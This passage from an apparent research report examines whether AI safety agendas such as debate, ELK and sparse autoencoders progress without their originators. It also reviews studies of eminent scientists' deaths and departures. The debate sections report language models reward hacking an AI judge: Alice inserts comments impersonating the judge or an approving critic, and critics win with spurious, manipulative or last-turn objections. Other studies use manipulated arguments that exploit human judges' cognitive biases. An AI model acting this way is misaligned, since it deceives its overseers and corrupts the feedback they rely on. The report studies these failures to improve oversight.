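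| Date | Work | Main contribution | Irving or Christiano an author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | The debate game and the PSPACE result | Both |
| 2019 | *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* | A formal model of when honesty wins | Neither |
| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | Cross-examination and obfuscated arguments | Christiano |
| 2023 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Doubly-efficient debate | Irving |
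| 2025 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Prover-estimator debate | Irving |
| February 2026 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | How much of a debate the judge must read | Irving |
| July 2026 | Chen and colleagues | Checking a single AI system without debate | Neither |
| October 2026 | Li and colleagues | A simpler protocol and a proof of its limits | Neither |

Until mid-2026, every new debate protocol in the table had Irving or Christiano as an author. The 2019 model shows that other people were interested early on, but it seems to have had little influence on this line of work, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss it in the related-work sections of their 2023 and 2025 papers. They do mention 2023 work by other researchers on how AI systems could learn good strategies in games as large as debate, but that work is about training rather than the rules of debate.

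The gap between 2020 and 2023 is what we would expect if taste is local. Christiano was working on ELK and Irving on language models, and work on the theory resumed when Irving came back to it. But other people may have had little reason to work on debate in those years. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had considered language models too weak to hold an open-ended debate, and theorists who did not follow AI safety may never have heard of the problem.

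The necessary mathematics was already public. Computer scientists had studied the equivalent of competing provers since 1981, and a 1997 paper proved strong results about them. As with SAEs, the originators saw a use for an older field's tools that its specialists had not. This showed good research taste, but the insight had been available to anyone since they published it in 2018.

The work of 2026 fits the belief in written agendas better. Outsiders repaired the originator's theorem, and within three months of the revised paper they had a better protocol. They replaced a faulty definition, connected it to fractional block sensitivity (an existing measure of how easily errors in a function's inputs can change its output), and strengthened the protocol's guarantees. This went beyond proving statements that Irving's group had left for them. If choosing good definitions is the hardest part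 of mathematics, as Resolution suggests, some of the hard work came from people outside the original team.

It is less clear how independent they were. Brown-Cohen, a co-author of the October paper, had written three earlier papers with Irving and could pass on what he had learned. By then Chen, Li and Xun had also co-written the revised prover-estimator paper with Irving. On the earlier scale of absence, their protocol therefore counts as work by an originator's former collaborators. The author list doesn't show which of the four had the main idea.

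Chen, Kalai and Xi are a better example of outsiders, because none of them co-wrote any other paper in the table, though this doesn't rule out other contact with Irving's group. They took the problem from published work, including a statement by UK AISI's alignment team that results about interactive proofs are relevant to AI safety only if they hold when part of the computation is a black box. They accepted that standard but questioned whether debate was needed at all, which is a bolder step than improving its rules.

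The timing also supports the view that feedback matters most. The paper by Chen, Kalai and Xi came more than eight years after the original proposal, but only about a year after the prover-estimator paper. Between 2018 and 2025, Irving and his co-authors turned a loose analogy into a precise model, with human judgement as a black box, limits on the debaters' computing power and a formal condition on arguments. Once the model existed, a theorist could find a mistake in it or improve on it without knowing much about AI safety.

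Although the proofs could be checked, three authors, one of them an originator, published a paper whose main theorem was wrong, and the corrected version came 13 months later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had put the main theorem of their 2023 paper into Lean, software that checks every step of a proof, though they say they did so mostly to learn the software. This kind of check can catch a false proof without an originator's help, but it can't establish whether stability is the right requirement for an argument.

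Li and colleagues proved that black-box protocols have reached their limit, which may make the next advance harder for pure theorists. To go further, theorists will need assumptions about how people judge claims, such as which mistakes they make and whether those mistakes are random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already asked in 2023 what happens when judges are wrong about a whole class of questions. Mathematicians can work out what follows from an assumption, but they need experiments with human judges to know which assumptions are realistic.

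## Whether debate experiments by other groups were informative

Theorists of debate usually treat the judge as fixed, so experiments are needed to find out how often real judges pick the right side. Experiments can also show what AI systems learn when a judge's verdict determines their reward, which is the use of debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. None of the three co-wrote any of the experimental papers discussed below.

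### When the judge can't see the text

Early results were mixed, partly because the experiments differed in what the judge could read. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for answers to reading-comprehension questions, in one turn or two, while other people judged. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes an experiment in which the debaters could read the text but the judge could not. In that experiment, debate beat consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

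In 2024, Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judges. They found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, especially after the researchers had optimised the debaters to be persuasive. The same year, a Google DeepMind team tried problems in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

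Hiding the text matters because debaters can then help the judge just by quoting it. Suppose the question is why a character in a story sold her house. A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess, so a debater who quotes the page where the character learns of her brother's debts supplies most of the answer. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer can leave that page out, but in a debate the opponent will quote it. If the judge has read the story too, quotations add little, and debate helps only if it makes the judge reason better about the evidence.

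In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suspect that some of the early gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking. Hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to make the judge weaker than the debaters, but someone supervising a superhuman system may have all the evidence and still not understand it. The experiments that hid nothing were closer to that situation, and their results were weaker.

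The early experiments also mostly measured how debate affected the judge's accuracy, as Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. The 2018 proposal, however, was about training the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train them, but each debater had to defend a wrong answer about half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model more likely to choose the right answer.

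### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues returned to the harder case, where the judge sees everything. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution, and another copy of the same model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. Consultancy is the same, but without the critic. They used 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning about patterns in grids.

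The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct and incorrect solutions. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every one is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.41. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Verdicts the judge had checked: consultancy, then debate |
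|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. These judges accepted fewer incorrect solutions without rejecting many more correct ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it.

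This result is more useful than another average gain or loss because a developer could measure both conditions before relying on debate. But in every pairing, either both conditions held or both failed, so the experiment can't show that both are necessary. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. For the larger Qwen pair, it fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's own summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives a competing explanation, that debate helped when the judge was above a capability threshold. The paper argues that the judge's raw ability does not predict which pairs benefit. But among the three coding pairs, the one that benefited had the strongest judge, and five pairs in total are too few to settle the question.

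Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings that benefited, judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time. This is awkward for debate, which in theory gets its power from long exchanges, but these tasks may not need them. A critic can refute a program by naming one input on which it fails, which leaves little to argue about. The experiment supports using a single critique on problems of this kind, but provides little evidence about problems where the flaw is many steps deep. It also did not test obfuscated arguments, which Elasky and colleagues think do not directly apply to their format.

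### People and AI models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges and weaker AI judges on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, with one true and one false in each pair, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One of these developments was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns per side.

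The team recruited 507 people for five experiments. Participants chose a statement, read an exchange or took part in one, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken general view of the topic, so the experimenters could see whether debate corrected people or misled them.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. These percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. The rise with debate was statistically significant, but these judges were still only moderately better than a coin toss. They also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left them more room to improve.

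Debate did not affect AI judges consistently. When the team let them start from their own beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite statistically significant, and the accuracy of three other commercial models hardly changed. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, since at least one of the weaker AI models did correct its judgments.

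Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, whereas most of the human judges had not come across them. If that is the reason, the human result resembles those of the early experiments that hid a text from the judge. It is encouraging evidence that debate helps people judge subjects they don't know, but weaker evidence that it helps them judge reasoning they can't follow.

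Carro and colleagues also tested the use of several judges, which Irving and UK AISI had suggested. Researchers who had considered judges' systematic errors had argued that a diverse jury might resist them. Combining human judges' answers, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. For AI judges, discussion helped only when the panel contained different models. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, whether or not the majority was right.

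### Moving a judge without new evidence

In 2019, Irving and Amanda Askell called for social scientists to test how people judge adversarial arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University took up that call in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They used four detective stories with known culprits. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Judges who hadn't read the story then decided who was guilty.

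In most of the 68 debates, the team had one side's arguments rewritten to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. Some became longer or used more jargon. Others contained logical fallacies or used early information to anchor the judge's view. The debaters could still use only facts from the story. Each of the 369 judges read one debate.

The manipulations moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If half of judges would choose a side in an ordinary debate, roughly 59% would choose it when its arguments were manipulated, and roughly 41% when its opponent's were. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study doesn't show which of them work.

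Liu and colleagues also screened the debates, keeping a manipulated version only if at least one of six language models changed its verdict in the intended direction and none changed in the other. Typical jargon or padding might therefore sway a judge less than the examples they kept. But training selects for much the same thing, because a debater gets more reward for whatever moves the judge. An important difference from training is that Liu and colleagues manipulated one side at a time. Two trained debaters could both use such techniques, and some of the effect might cancel out.

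Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could also come from the first pair of stories being easier. An earlier study of AI judges, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), had found an advantage for the second speaker. It compared debates in which the second speaker could answer the first with debates in which both spoke at once.

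In that earlier study, language models were also more persuasive on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions when they defended the position they already favoured. This is somewhat encouraging for debate because it fits the hope that lying is harder than telling the truth, though "lying" here means arguing against one's own opinion rather than stating something false. However, when another model compared the arguments side by side, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's opinion.

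### What debaters learn from training

The 2026 experiments described so far all ran debates between models that had already been trained. Training models through debate is a harsher test, because exploiting a weakness that sways a judge only slightly in one debate may become a model's standard tactic after it is rewarded over thousands of debates.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means learning to get high rewards from the judge without doing the task well. A model called Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, and a copy of it called Bob criticises the solution. A weaker model then judges the result eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, Alice gets a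 reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The team knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. Her solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge or an approving Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

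With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Its peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model that the team rewarded directly for right answers. So debate recovered a bit under half of the accuracy lost by relying on an AI judge:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 0.45$$

Kenton and colleagues rightly care more about the levelling off than about the extra two points. On a task without known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop there. The 45% is also rather uncertain, since it depends on a single run with direct rewards. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and gave half of each batch to training Bob, so Alice changed more slowly, which might account for some of the delay in hacking.

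Bob was a less careful critic than the team had hoped. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also used capital letters and bold text and complained about trivial ambiguities. Without a word limit he won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will hack the judge unless the designers restrict it. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, Bob learned to attack them, because only attacks earned him a reward.

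The team also tested a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to respond in fewer than fifty words. With this judge, letting Alice reply to Bob kept the judge more reliable and improved Alice's accuracy. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge, which is consistent with what Elasky and colleagues found about rebuttals. Extra rounds may therefore matter mainly when the judge can't work out the answer for itself, which is the situation debate's originators had in mind. The replies were still not well argued, since Alice started writing in capitals too and accused Bob of various failings.

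In 2026, Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau also trained debaters on mathematics. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In one version, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, but the proposer kept improving, presumably because correct solutions were still more likely to be accepted than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that the problems were too easy for the model, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. Both teams found that critics learn to fool the judge, and the DeepMind team found one way to contain this.

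The two lines of work gave conflicting results on whether the critic needs training. One group, led by Gould and including Pfau, imitated training by sampling many arguments and keeping those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the critic's best arguments added little. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, a critic that never learned did no better than no critic. The results may differ because Gould's group only imitated training, or because the tasks were different. The conflict needs resolving because the 2018 proposal depends on two debaters improving against each other.

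A successful result in mathematics also wouldn't show whether debate makes a model honest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that only Alice's first answer matters after training, so Bob may lie if this leads to better solutions. Buhl's safety-case sketch, however, requires the agent itself to be mostly honest. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, so the training that improved Alice's solutions also rewarded the model for bluffing as Bob. It is unknown whether this affects the model's behaviour elsewhere, and the team leaves the connection with deception to later work.

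### Which teams had ties to the originators

In the debate experiments of 2026, both teams that trained debaters included a former collaborator of Irving's. But authorship and acknowledgements show no tie between an originator and the teams that tested finished models at length.

| Team | Closest visible tie to an originator | Trained the debaters? |
|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | None, though the paper thanks an unnamed mentor | No |
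| Carro and colleagues | None | No |
| Liu and colleagues | None | No |
| Gould's group | Pfau co-wrote the safety-case sketch with Irving | No, imitated it by sampling |
| Wells's group | Pfau again | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Brown-Cohen co-wrote three papers on debate theory with Irving | Yes |

The earlier experiments were partly independent of the originators. Samuel Bowman co-wrote those by Parrish, Michael and Khan and their colleagues, and in 2022 he was first author of an Anthropic paper on supervising AI systems whose many authors included Amodei. DeepMind's 2024 team already included Brown-Cohen. The 2024 self-play study was more independent, since its three authors' only visible tie to an originator was having worked with people like Bowman. It is also the exception to the pattern, because they trained their debaters.

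Adopters also learned from one another. Elasky and colleagues built on software that Samuel Arnesen had written for the self-play study, and thanked his co-author Julian Michael for helpful conversations. This is some evidence that people who take up an agenda can develop and share know-how without relying on those who started it.

### Whether outsiders found anything new

Teams without ties to debate's originators found that debate depends on the judge examining the objections it hears, a condition that the theory had mostly overlooked. Theorists ask whether an honest debater can point to a flaw that a judge would recognise, but Elasky and colleagues found that some judges barely look at the flaws pointed out to them. A critic's objection does little to help a judge that merely reports it as one side's opinion, and better debate rules will not help unless they get such judges to examine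 the objection.

DeepMind had a related problem three months later, when it used the known answers to train a critic. The critic learned quite well to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but learned only slowly to convince the judge of the difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. A small outside team had therefore used a cheap experiment to find a problem that also mattered in expensive training runs.

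The evidence on rhetoric is less original, since Liu and colleagues roughly measured a danger the originators had already described. It is still useful to theorists who want to make assumptions about judges' mistakes, because it gives them some evidence that the mistakes are not random and that a debater can push them in its favor.

Part of this literature is repetitive. Several papers compare debate with consultancy on a new set of models and report gains in some cases and losses in others. These results go out of date quickly, and small differences are hard to interpret because the results depend on prompts. The work was most informative when a team varied something that could explain the gains or losses, such as who could see the text or how the judge used an objection.

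None of the three outside teams of 2026 tested whether debate training works. Elasky and colleagues explicitly leave that question aside, and Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use manipulative techniques instead of checking whether they would learn them. A believer in local taste would expect people close to the originators to keep to the original question and others to study something easier to measure, as happened here. Money is an alternative explanation, but only a partial one, because although no outside group could have retrained a large Gemini model, a single run by Wells's group cost about $250 in computing. Getting two models to learn against each other is also technically awkward, and the skill to do it may be scarcer than the money.

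The ties to debate's originators are looser than we would expect if success depended on local taste. Irving did not co-write either training paper, and Brown-Cohen is one of eleven authors on the DeepMind paper. Two of the others are Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who designed the gated SAE, and Rohin Shah, who helped show what CCS was actually detecting. Their record across three agendas that neither of them started seems to reflect general research skill more than knowledge passed down from one set of originators.

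Ties to the originators also did nothing to solve the problem of feedback. Like Elasky's team, DeepMind chose tasks with known answers. Kenton and colleagues say debate would be most useful for open-ended research and value judgements, but they warn that judges may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one on such tasks. They suggest using a stronger AI model's answers in place of known correct ones. Both outsiders and insiders could then run the experiment, but the stronger model could be fooled too.

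## How far the three cases can separate agendas from people

The table below compares the evidence from the three cases. The grades are this report's own, and another reader could reasonably change some of them. The last five columns are the five measures of productivity. A dash means a measure doesn't apply or there is no good evidence either way. For theory, a stronger guarantee counts as a gain on the agenda's own metrics. For testing, the column on strong baselines shows how the agenda's methods did in the tests.

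| Case and work | Originators' presence | New ideas | Own metrics | Strong baselines | Errors corrected | Original problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK ideas: the 2022 contest | None for most entrants, apart from ARC's replies | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | No |
| ELK theory: ARC's work on explanations | Christiano an author of some of it | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | No |
| ELK method: contrast-consistent search | None among the authors | Yes | Yes | No | – | No |
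| ELK testing: what the probes had found | Comments from Christiano | Partly | – | No | Yes | No |
| SAE ideas: circuits | Mostly authors, but one group had none | Yes | – | – | – | Partly |
| SAE method: new designs | Former collaborators, with originators' comments | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| SAE testing: detection and steering | From former collaborators' teams to no tie | Partly | – | No | Yes | – |
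| Debate theory to early 2026 | Authors of nearly all of it | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Partly |
| Debate theory from mid-2026 | Recent co-authors, and one group with no visible tie | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Partly |
| Debate method: training debaters | Mostly teams with a former co-author | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Debate testing: finished models in 2026 | No visible tie | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | – |

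Researchers at every distance from the originators corrected errors well. Nobody, including the originators, got further than "partly" on the original problem. These two columns therefore provide little evidence about whether originators matter.

A bigger difficulty is that the originators' involvement varies mostly with the type of work. Former collaborators designed the new SAEs, and complete outsiders ran most of the 2026 tests of debate. If the designs and the tests differ in quality, the reason could be the people or the task. A clean comparison needs the same kind of work done with and without an originator. Debate theory comes closest, but Irving's presence was not the only difference between the two periods. By mid-2026, outsiders also had a precise model to start from.

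A stricter reading would also change some grades. The contest gets "partly" for new ideas because ARC reported some tricks it had not seen before, but someone who counted only major ideas would grade it "no", since nobody won the $50,000 prize.

### Why the comparison isn't clean

Researchers take up agendas that look promising, so these three are not a random sample, and this distorts the comparison in two opposite ways.

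An agenda's early success is partly luck. Suppose half of the variation in how good first papers look comes from the agenda and half from luck. Then an agenda whose first paper looks 10 points better than average is, on average, only 5 points better. Its later papers will tend to be about 5 points better than average, whoever writes them. The work would therefore seem to get worse after adopters took over, even if they were as good as the originators.

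Leaving out agendas that never spread creates the opposite distortion, making written agendas seem more self-sufficient than they are. If only the originator could make sense of an agenda, it would probably attract no adopters, and nobody would think to include it in a comparison like this.

Many of the adopters had also learned from originators or worked with them. When a former colleague of Olah's leads a team that improves SAEs, the team's success doesn't show whether the written agenda was enough or whether the colleague also brought something from his time with Olah.

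The originators of SAEs and debate also kept working on their agendas while others took them up, so an adopter's success doesn't show that the agenda could stay productive without its originators. The originators' presence may also have held adopters back by discouraging them from challenging the usual approach.

Meanwhile, the tools available to everyone improved. Debate experiments would have become more informative as language models got better at arguing, regardless of who ran them, and Gemma Scope made outsiders' tests of SAEs more informative.

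Three cases are also very few. If each agenda had an even chance of seeming to favour either side, all three would agree a quarter of the time by luck. The cases are not independent either, since Christiano and several of the adopters worked on more than one of them.

### Dividing the credit for one idea

Even with perfect evidence, there might be no single answer, because the contributions of an agenda and of people may not be additive. David Dalrymple's request to share his ELK prize is a small example. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's list of first-round winners, he put Scott Viteri's share at 25% and said he believed ARC had paid it. He based the figure on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain.

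The rule imagines the contributors joining one at a time. Each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds, averaged over every order in which they could have joined. For two people, $i$ and $j$, this gives

$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(i) + v(i,j) - v(j)\right]$$

where $v$ is what a person or pair would achieve without anyone else.

Count what the two achieved together as 1. Dalrymple's estimate that Viteri's comment had doubled his chance of having the idea makes him worth 0.5 alone. Assume also that Viteri's comment would have led nowhere without Dalrymple, so that Viteri alone is worth 0. If Dalrymple joins first, he contributes 0.5 and Viteri adds the other 0.5. If Viteri joins first, he contributes nothing and Dalrymple adds 1. Viteri's average is therefore

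$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0) = 0.25$$

and Dalrymple gets the remaining 0.75.

The 25% depends heavily on the assumption about Viteri. If there had been a chance worth 0.2 that someone else would turn his comment into the same idea, his share would have been $(0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35$. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so the percentage comes from applying a precise rule to two guesses.

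Suppose an originator has a good problem but no time to work on it, and an adopter has time but would never have thought of the problem. Each alone achieves 0 and together they achieve 1, so the formula gives each of them half. But removing either one loses the whole result. Someone who correctly measured only what happens when originators leave would therefore give the originator all the credit, while someone who correctly measured only what happens when adopters lose interest would give it all to the adopter.

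A less extreme case is probably more typical. Suppose the originator has a 30% chance of solving a problem alone, an adopter who works only from the published text has a 20% chance, and together they have a 90% chance. The Shapley shares are 50 percentage points for the originator and 40 for the adopter. Of those 90 points, 30 clearly belong to the originator and 20 to the adopter. The other 40 exist only because the two work together, and the formula splits them evenly by convention.

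A funder can mostly ignore the shares and ask what a particular grant would change. Paying for the originator's time raises the chance of success from 20% to 90% if the adopter is already at work, and from zero to 30% if there is no adopter. Because the originator's value depends on who else is working on the agenda, it is often wrong to frame the choice as "the agenda or the people".

### When star scientists die

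It is easier to learn what researchers contribute when they leave a field for reasons unrelated to their research. Economists have found many such cases among biomedical scientists who died while still active.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent scientists who died suddenly and their 5,267 coauthors at American medical schools. They matched nearly every coauthor with a similar scientist whose eminent coauthor was still alive, then compared how the two groups' publications changed, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

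The bereaved coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, or about 5% excluding papers written with the star, and did not recover. Interrupted projects do not explain most of the decline, because the average pair had last published together nine years before the death.

Coauthors lost more when their subject was closer to the star's, as measured by overlap in keywords. The estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of coauthors with the most overlap and 6–7% for the rest, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Coauthors at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere. Former trainees of the star also lost no more than other coauthors, but they made up only about 8% of the group and the estimate for them is imprecise.

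Coauthors of highly cited stars seemed to lose more than others did, while those of especially well-funded stars did not. From this and the effect of subject, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than access to money. This is probably the best evidence from any field that part of the value depends on certain people, but the coauthors' output fell by only 8%.

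These results leave out everyone who had never worked with the star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a later paper, covers them. It tracks 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists had recently led research when they died. An algorithm defined each subfield by finding articles on similar topics, regardless of who had written or cited them. The comparison group was about 31,000 subfields of similar scientists who had not died.

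Relative to the comparison subfields, articles by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% and articles by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Research in most of these subfields was already slowing down, so the rise generally means that non-collaborators' articles declined less where the star had died. For example, if their articles fell from 10 a year to 8 in the comparison subfields, they would have fallen to about 8.7 where the star had died. In total, the subfields that had lost a star produced about 5% more articles than expected, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

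The fall in collaborators' output looks much steeper than in the earlier study partly because the figure includes only articles in the star's own subfield. Some collaborators may simply have moved to other topics.

Most of the new articles came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but drew on research from outside it, and an unusually large share of their articles was influential. The number of articles by non-collaborators in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom half hardly changed.

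The stars had apparently kept outsiders away without doing anything to exclude them. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on grant review panels for the main American funder, and another three had edited journals. Newcomers arrived mainly in the subfields of the most eminent stars, which suggests they had not wanted to compete with a leading figure. Fewer came where the star's collaborators controlled more of the funding, though that evidence is weaker.

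Whether this counts as an agenda surviving its originator depends on whether "agenda" means the questions or the approach to them. The number of articles on the questions did not fall, but the growth came mostly from articles that did not build on the star's own work, in which newcomers took a different approach to the same problem.

The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their articles in the star's subfield replaced articles they would have written on other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, partly because a leading figure may help a young field by keeping it to shared assumptions and methods.

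### Losing colleagues, coauthors and teachers

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing university scientists who had a Jewish grandparent or whom it considered politically unreliable. Onozuka (2012), a Japanese summary of research on the dismissals, reports that German universities lost 13–18% of their researchers within about a year. Some departments lost more than half, while others at the same university lost nobody. The dismissed scientists were better than average and included several Nobel laureates.

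The dismissals were a catastrophe for the people who lost their posts, but they also give economists a way to measure what colleagues contribute, because the losses did not depend on how productive the remaining scientists were. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at every German university from 1925 to 1938. If good colleagues make the scientists around them more productive, those who stayed in the worst-hit departments should have published less than those in departments that lost nobody. He found no such effect, even when departments lost very good scientists.

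By contrast, a 2009 version of Waldinger's study reports that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. This result deserves a little less weight because the published paper's abstract doesn't mention it, but it agrees with the evidence from deaths, which showed an effect of subject but not of location.

The evidence from the dismissals counts against Resolution's argument that strong researchers should work in the same building. But that evidence is about scientists who lost good colleagues in their department, and professors in a 1930s physics department had their own projects. Resolution wants people to work on shared projects, so it is mostly offering them good collaborators.

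Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* says that the quality of a department mattered a lot to how its PhD students fared, but made no difference to professors' output. An experienced researcher who takes up an agenda may therefore need its originators much less than a newcomer does. The finding supports part of the case for mentorship, which concerns how people learn to do research rather than whether they need the originators afterwards.

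Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared the loss of scientists with the loss of facilities, using the same dismissals and the Allied bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its facilities. The drop from losing scientists doesn't contradict his finding that the remaining scientists carried on as before, because the department also lost the papers that the dismissed scientists would have written.

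### Learning to build a laser

None of these studies can show what originators know that their papers leave out. Collins (1974) studied this kind of knowledge directly in *The TEA Set*. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new kind of gas laser in 1970, and the following year Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The parts were fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether a laboratory had succeeded, because the laser either worked or did not.

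No laboratory in the study had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there were plenty of papers. The successful ones learned by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff with a laboratory that already had one. Four of the 12 recorded transfers of knowledge involved somebody moving for a longer period.

The lasers were hard to copy partly because their builders did not know which details mattered. One laser worked because of the electrical properties of its transformer, which its builders thought unimportant. Another design needed electrodes with a particular curve, and the source laboratory supplied the equations and gave the impression that they had to be followed very precisely. One British laboratory couldn't achieve that precision. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium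 banister rail. Both of these lasers worked.

Two attempts to learn the skill from someone who had all the specifications but had never built a laser also failed. In every successful transfer, the laboratory that helped had a working laser.

Some of the missing knowledge, however, was secret rather than tacit. The early papers were mainly meant to establish who had been first. Scientists who felt they were competing would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, and one described his policy as telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A more generous author can solve the problem of secrecy. A later article gave scale drawings and even part numbers, but an American group that wanted to follow it still telephoned the authors first and changed its plans as a result.

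Collins says he chose this case because it suited his argument. The field was new, so nobody had learned the relevant skills as a student, and the skills were visible in the equipment. His evidence shows that written instructions can fail even when the goal is clear and people are trying hard, but not how often this happens.

### What carries over to alignment research

Unlike the laser, some SAE work could be taken up without visiting the lab that originated it. Nanda replicated Anthropic's SAEs within the month, and anyone with a suitable computer could run OpenAI's code. Software has far fewer hidden details than a home-made laser because the code contains every step. Nanda had worked with Olah, so his speed doesn't prove that a stranger could have done the same, but the many later users of public SAEs didn't need to visit Anthropic.

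Researchers can't learn from shared code how to judge whether an experiment means anything. The laser builders knew when they had failed. A group that trains an SAE with excellent scores but no practical use has no such signal, and a group working on ELK may not know what success would look like. Personal contact could therefore matter less for building things in alignment research than it did for lasers, and more for deciding what to build. This is a guess, since Collins studied only how the lasers were built.

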